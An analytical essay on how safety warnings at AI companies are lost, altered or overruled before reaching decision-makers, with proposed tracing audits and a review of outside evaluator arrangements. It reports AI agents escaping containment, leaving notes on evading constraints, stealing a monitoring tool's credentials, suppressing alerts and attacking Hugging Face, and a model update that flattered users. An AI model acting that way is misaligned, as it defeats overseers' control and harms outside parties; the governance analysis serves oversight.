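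An earlier warning went even higher, directly to the board, so it did not pass through intermediate summaries. According to Newser's *OpenAI Kept Mum After Hacker Stole Its Secrets*, a technical programme manager wrote in a memo that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him, for reasons it said were unrelated. It disputed his description of its security and said it had told the board about the hack reported in the article before he joined.

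### California's allegations and OpenAI's reply

State attorneys general claimed in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (4 August 2026) that OpenAI had been "on notice" of the risks. They cited an agent that had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. They were quoting someone else's account, and OpenAI published its own three weeks later. The notes are evidence that a warning sign existed, but not that anyone senior saw it.

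California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the agents' escape in the weeks before the attack, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state makes these claims "on information and belief", which means it believes they are true but may not have direct knowledge of them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on any of them.

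A company has ignored a warning, rather than missed it, only if someone with the power to act received it. The emails might support "ignored", at least for the general concern about monitoring, while the published timeline of the sightings mostly supports "missed". Internal messages that emerge in the case could settle which happened in June.

The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on how the company found out. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that its own security tool raised an alert on 19 July, and that its staff then found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face. However, Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

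Bonta adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count of incidents, not of confirmed attacks on outsiders, and it does not show how many of them a senior leader heard about at the time.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri's statement, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, also describes an extensive and transparent effort since July to understand what happened. The first point has some merit, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes. But neither point addresses the allegation about warnings.

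### Changes to OpenAI's alerts

Under changes announced in August, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research teams within 30 minutes of spotting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Under the new rule, responders would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. But the June alert was genuine, and the responders correctly traced its cause and thought it acceptable. The outcome under the new rule would therefore depend on how severely the rules classed that behaviour, and in August OpenAI was still working out the classes. OpenAI also planned to settle who may approve a restart, which would cover the decision of 7 July.

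OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate assumes that the alert gets through. On 19 July the agents obtained credentials belonging to the tool that had raised the alarm. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Agents can therefore block a warning before any person has seen it.

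### Google's risk evaluation of Bard

In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products recommended against launching the company's chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google released Bard that month, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Their evaluation went to Jen Gennai, who led the company's responsible innovation group. In April the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that she had removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg reported that she had overruled the evaluation. Gennai told the Times she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks and harms. She said reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against the launch, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg she had passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business,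 who approved a limited experimental launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

Both sides agree that she edited the document before the decision makers got it, but they disagree about whether her edits made it milder. Publishing both versions would settle that. By her account, the leaders may even have had a longer list of risks than the reviewers wrote. But if the Times is right, they apparently did not have the reviewers' conclusion. Approval is much easier when a document lists risks without a conclusion, because nobody has to disagree with the reviewers.

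A manager who thinks reviewers have exceeded their role can attach a note saying so and still forward their words unchanged, as the secretaries of energy and defence must do with the nuclear laboratories' assessments.

### What OpenAI's directors heard about safety approvals

Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed powerful models before release through a joint Deployment Safety Board. In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors were considering three contentious additions to GPT-4. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that Altman told them the safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

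Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without first getting the safety board's approval. In Hagey's account, nobody mentioned this to the directors during a six-hour board meeting. One director heard of it on the way out, when an employee asked whether the directors knew. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. In 2024 it confirmed to the New York Times that the test had used one, and that the safety board's review came later.

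Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded that an outside law firm's review had found that the old board did not fire Altman in November 2023 over concerns about product safety. That finding may be true, but it does not rebut Toner's claims, because the directors could have received wrong information about safety and fired Altman for other reasons.

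Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, he said that most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had known some of its claims only secondhand. The directors were trying to get around unreliable summaries from the chief executive, but they relied partly on another summary to do so. Toner's request for the paperwork took one question and was a better check.

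### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a post on 2 May, the company said some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". But its automated tests looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI launched the update because of those results, which it later said was the wrong decision.

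Whoever made the decision had both the testers' opinion and the favourable figures. But the figures were biased towards flattery, because people tend to like it and the trial measured whether users liked the model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery internally, but its launch checks did not test for it. The testers' unease was therefore the only evidence of the real problem, and it was also the vaguest evidence available. Boisjoly was in the same position when NASA asked him to quantify his fear about cold seals.

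The account comes entirely from OpenAI and leaves out who made the decision. It is still fairly good evidence, because the company published it within a week and against its own interest. OpenAI promised that such problems could block future launches even when the only sign of them is a tester's judgement.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what staff authorised it to do. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) goes further, reporting an announcement that the model will not be released.

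Knowing how this warning succeeded would be useful, but the public record does not show who first raised the concern, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, or whether Altman, a delegate or the board committee made the decision. Staff may have met no resistance when they presented the results, or they may have had to argue for weeks.

The circumstances favoured them. OpenAI had already paused work on its most capable models, The Next Web had reported a subpoena from Alabama and a demand from 15 states to preserve documents, and another escape would have been extremely damaging. The evidence also came from tests for unwanted behaviour on a model awaiting release, so it was relevant to a release decision that somebody had to make. The team that saw agents on the internet in May had no such decision to which its finding was relevant.

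### Lost, changed or overruled

The labels below are the best fit to incomplete evidence, and the last column lists what could change them.

| Warning | Best fit | What could change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings of agents, May and June 2026 | Lost | A record that a senior leader received them |
| Emails to OpenAI executives | Overruled | Evidence that the executives misunderstood the concern |
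| Reviewers' evaluation of Bard | Changed | The two versions of the document |
| Safety approvals for GPT-4 additions | Changed | Minutes of what Altman told the directors |
| Microsoft's test in India | Lost, until an employee spoke up | Evidence that a director already knew |
| Testers' doubts about GPT-4o | Overruled | Original comments much stronger than "slightly off" |
| Test results for GPT-6.1 Astra | Reached someone who could stop the release | An account of how the decision was made |

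The GPT-4o label is uncertain because "slightly off" is OpenAI's summary of what several testers told it. If one of them wrote that the model praised dangerous ideas, the case would belong in the same category as Bard.

Six of these seven warnings concern OpenAI, which has had a boardroom crisis, a major lawsuit with depositions and an attack on another company. Such events bring internal messages to light. OpenAI also published its own timeline of the Hugging Face incident, and a company that had kept quiet would look better in this table. The count therefore doesn't show that OpenAI handles warnings worse than its rivals.

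Selection also distorts the picture in the other direction, by hiding successes. Suppose a company receives 200 serious warnings and handles 180 of them well. If one in five of the mishandled warnings becomes public, but only one in a hundred of the others, the public will hear of about four failures and two successes. The company will then seem to mishandle about two-thirds of its warnings, when it actually mishandles one in ten. These numbers are invented, and the real rate could just as easily be much worse than one in ten.

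The seven cases still show that a finding can get lost between responders and their own leaders in nine days, and that a director can correct a false impression by asking for a document. To learn how often either happens, an outsider would also need to know about the uneventful cases. Senate investigators looking into NORAD's false alarms could count the 147 possible threats that its duty officers had discussed and dismissed. OpenAI's report gives no comparable number for the alerts its responders handled that summer, so the advice of 27 June could have been a rare mistake or one of many.

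## Auditing the path from finding to decision

To estimate how often findings fail to reach the person who makes the launch decision, an auditor can pick ordinary findings, mostly from launches that went well, and trace each one up the reporting chain. Accident investigators work in the opposite direction, starting with a disaster and tracing back to the findings that might have prevented it.

An audit of the chain checks whether the official who approved the launch knew what the specialists knew. It is separate from an audit of the system, which checks whether the rocket or AI model is dangerous. A rocket can be safe even if the chain loses a third of its findings, provided none of the lost findings mattered on that flight. An official can also have all the findings and still approve something dangerous.

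An auditor of the reporting chain compares what the valve engineers wrote with what the official read. This takes less technical skill than testing the valve, because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a late valve would split a fuel line. The audit does require access to drafts, minutes and internal messages, but at an AI company it may not require access to the model.

### Following a finding in both directions

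Financial auditors trace receipts forward into the accounts to find transactions that were left out, and trace entries back to receipts to find recorded transactions that never happened. Both directions are also useful for auditing risk findings.

For the forward trace, the auditor samples the lowest-level records available, such as test logs, alerts, engineers' notes and the messages in which staff first mention a problem. A sample from the official hazard register would miss the worst failures, although it would be easier to draw, because the register omits findings that nobody entered. For example, the team's own messages or logs were probably the only place an auditor could have found the May sighting of OpenAI's agents on a message board.

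The auditor then collects every later document that should mention the finding, up to the decision record, and compares the wording, severity and caveats. For the invented valve example, the comparison would look like this.

| Document | Test result | All test valves from one batch | Heater and valve tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' report | 5% closed late, plausible range 0.6% to 17% | Mentioned | Not yet |
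| Manager's half page | 5% closed late | Missing | Needed before the risk is low |
| Review board's record | Item closed | Missing | A condition of closing the item |
| Official's briefing | "Closed" | Missing | Missing |

The manager left out the range and the batch at the first step, and the staff who compile briefings left out the unfinished test at the last, so they need to change different things.

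The auditor next asks the engineers what they meant and the official what they understood when they signed. Ideally, this happens before either sees the documents, since people easily misremember having already known what they have just read. Interviews also cover what nobody wrote down. William Lucas, the director of NASA's Marshall centre, heard about Challenger's seals in a conversation at five in the morning, so an auditor who traced only the paperwork would have missed the step at which the engineers' judgement changed.

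A finding may stop partway because a manager had the authority to settle it and a good reason for doing so. The auditor should look for that reason in the record, then sort each finding into one of four groups: it reached the launch official intact, someone with authority settled it lower down, it changed on the way, or it was lost. Whether a summary is fair or changes the finding is partly a matter of judgement, so two auditors should sort the findings separately and report how often they disagreed.

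In a backward trace, the auditor starts from the official's briefing and looks for the evidence behind each line. "Heater installed" should lead to an installation record. "Closed" should lead to the board's condition, and from there to the result of the combined test. If there is no result, the briefing claimed more than anyone had shown. A backward trace can also expose reassurance that somebody added along the way, which a forward trace can miss. For example, the last readiness review before Columbia's included the claim that the design of the foam ramp had not changed. However, a backward trace cannot find a warning that never reached the briefing.

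### How many findings to trace

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor traces 30 randomly chosen findings and none was lost. The chain could still be losing nearly one finding in ten. If it loses a share *p* of all findings, the chance of seeing no losses in 30 is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any loss rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate the auditor can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%.

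To show with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 2%, the auditor needs 0.98ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, where n is the number of findings traced. Dividing log 0.05 by log 0.98 gives 148.3, so the auditor must trace 149 findings without a loss. If no losses are found, three divided by the number traced approximates the upper limit on the rate.

| Findings traced | Lost | Highest loss rate still plausible |
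|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 149 | 0 | 2% |
| 236 | 1 | 2% |

An auditor needs to trace fewer findings in a small programme. If the programme produced only 200 findings, an auditor who traced 105 of them and found none missing could be 95% confident that fewer than four of the 200 were missing.

The loss rate for serious findings may matter more than the average. If 3% of findings are serious, there is about a 40% chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of them. The auditor should therefore sample serious findings separately and more heavily. But someone in the chain decided which findings were serious, and that decision may be the mistake. The auditor should therefore also sample some findings rated minor and have a specialist from another team rate them again.

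This arithmetic depends on random selection. If the company chooses which findings the auditor sees, or which staff may explain them, 149 clean traces are weak evidence.

AI agents could search thousands of documents for each finding much faster than people could. But the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to rely heavily on such agents, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Agents seem better suited to finding the documents than to comparing them, because an auditor who delegated the comparison could easily miss a dropped caveat that the agent had also dropped.

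### Internal audit and the three lines

A company's own staff could do this work. Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first is the teams that create the risks and manage them day to day. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board rather than the chief executive.

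Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied this model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*, with research and product teams as the first line. In a later article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he argued that internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risks. He also suggested that they could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Campos and colleagues also include an audit function in their framework for AI developers.

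OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would fit best in the second line because it judges individual releases. It couldn't credibly audit the path from finding to decision as well, since it would be checking what became of its own recommendations. A separate audit team could trace 30 findings a year and send the results directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The model has a mixed reputation in banking. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after a series of bank scandals, said that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission thought the model had blurred responsibilities, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. Staff in each of the three lines can also assume that another line will catch the problem. Internal auditors still depend on the company for their salaries,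 even if the board decides whether to dismiss them.

The banking criticism is strongest against audits that only check whether the right committees exist and have met. A result such as "two of the 30 findings never reached the person who approved the release" is much less likely to give false reassurance.

Another difficulty is that few people understand both auditing and AI evaluations. This matters less for tracing a finding than for most audit work, because the auditor can ask the original assessor whether the final wording is right.

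It is unclear how many AI companies have anything like this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of developers' safety practices, recommended that Meta establish ways to audit its safety framework.

### Proposals for outside audits

The most developed proposal for outside audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and many co-authors. It calls for auditors to check a company's safety claims and practices as well as its models, using confidential information under tight security. It also defines four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. These range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

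For a tracing audit, the levels would probably differ most in where the sample comes from. With a few weeks and limited access, an auditor would have to take the company's list of findings on trust. The auditor could then check whether summaries distort the findings on the list, but could not identify findings missing from it. To find those, the auditor needs to search the original records without having the company select them.

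Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published its principles for embedded evaluations on 3 November. In these evaluations, assessors test specific claims and report publicly on them. The approach could easily be extended to the path from finding to decision. A company might claim that every unresolved serious finding reached the person who approved the release, and an assessor could then quantify how well the records support that claim.

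Most existing practice examines the model rather than the path from finding to decision. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims, or add evidence, about its models' critical capabilities and safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that even these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They propose a common vocabulary for types of access, which would at least let readers compare evaluations.

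### What the law lets outsiders see

Companies can voluntarily use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Of the rules discussed here, the Code comes closest to covering the chain. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the whole process works. These responsibilities roughly match the three lines, with a board overseeing them.

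The company also sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. The report must justify the decision to go ahead and describe how the company made it, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. The Office also receives any available reports by those evaluators, so officials there could check whether an evaluator's warning appears in the company's justification. They can't do the same for a warning from the company's own staff that never reached the people writing the report. Charnock and colleagues also note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means.

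California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover how they review risk assessments before deploying a model. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it a summary of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

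California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But if a warning never reaches a company's leaders, the company can honestly publish a report that is wrong, and officials who read it will not notice that anything is missing. Such a warning is more likely to come out through an employee who uses the whistleblower channel. The law would help an auditor by requiring companies that remove trade secrets or other sensitive material from their published documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years.

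Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its published framework might confirm that the review group met, received a report and made a recommendation, without learning what the report left out. The audit would be much more informative if the auditor also had to trace a random sample of findings through to the launch decision.

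The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. All three could support a tracing audit. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report, it also gives no clear instructions on how the independent reviews should work. The companies have therefore filled in most of the details themselves.

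### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. He later called this "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord.

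The descriptions of scope below come from the announcements quoted by thezvi. The last column is an inference from them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Could it detect a warning that stopped halfway? |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | Only at the first step, between the model's behaviour and the monitoring records |
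| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Partly, since it can see flagged behaviour and talk to some staff |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Not at first, but perhaps in a planned second assessment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Very unlikely |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, then about eight more early in 2027. In the second period, OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results inform release decisions, which is the closest any of the four comes to examining the path from finding to decision. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR will set its own priorities within the selected training run, but OpenAI acknowledges this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour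 METR had proposed. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

These are mostly audits of the system, and good ones may well find dangers that OpenAI has missed. But as thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

The restrictions on talking to staff would make tracing difficult. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer whose warning was not acted on might not be approved, and might not want the company to know about the conversation.

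None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. Many findings first appear in workplace messages, so an assessor without them would mostly have to start from records that someone already chose to make.

The publication terms are another obstacle. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

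Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed her concern in a meeting. Apollo could not look up the messages from that week, so it would probably need OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn only that it had refused to confirm something. That is better than silence, because repeated refusals would be informative, but it is much less useful than the finding.

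OpenAI has some good reasons for caution, since its messages contain trade secrets and personal information. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, describes AI companies' fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Requiring outsiders to verify what employees tell them also protects the public from office gossip presented as fact.

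Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI told critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for checking timely safety claims.

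Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, and Mother Jones, which makes similar criticisms, belongs to an organisation that is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the critics are plainly right about access, because an employee can usually read the company's messages and talk to colleagues without asking. When Transluce returns in 2027, it should become clearer whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or only started slowly.

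### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's programme began a month earlier and gives one evaluator much more freedom. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

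| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six, for four months | Six |
| Staff | May talk to approved employees, and ask for others | Employees may share information as with a colleague |
| Internal systems | Selected models, data and monitoring records, but no Slack | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information | Anthropic may require them only in narrow categories set in advance |
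| Dispute over a redaction | Apollo may explain how it affects the conclusions | METR may say publicly whether it was justified |

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices, but METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval. Comparing METR's terms at Anthropic with those of OpenAI's four assessors is therefore a little unfair to OpenAI, since most of Anthropic's evaluators have less freedom than METR.

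Anthropic also seems to have reached these terms late. According to The Indian Express, both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, and Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by the 8th. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions.

METR had already done something close to a trace. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, describes the evidence METR saw: five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence let METR compare what Anthropic's internal reviewers thought with what the company published. The comparison covers the last step of the chain but not the earlier steps by which staff findings reached the reviewers.

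With its new access, METR could probably detect a warning that never reached decision-makers, if it looked for one. Employees can tell METR about such a warning, internal systems may contain a record of it, and Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing what it finds. But METR has the same access as the risk assessment teams, so if a warning never reached those teams because they couldn't see where it was written down, METR may not be able to see it either.

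Another weakness is the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This is a strong objection to any claim that METR has checked everything, but a weaker one to checking a random sample. If one person could trace a finding in two working days, for example, six people could trace 30 findings in two weeks and 149 in about ten. They could then estimate how much they might have missed, which is hard to do after reading whatever seemed most urgent.

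METR's independence is reasonably good but not complete. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can presumably criticize a developer without endangering its funding. But Anthropic chose METR, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to word its findings cautiously. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but banks accept those examiners because a regulator sends them and the bank can't ask them to leave.

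An auditor's report can also change before anyone senior reads it. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack during its preparation, and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same, but outsiders can't check this without the earlier draft. Assessors could avoid the problem by sending their unedited version to the board's safety committee on the day the company receives it for redaction.
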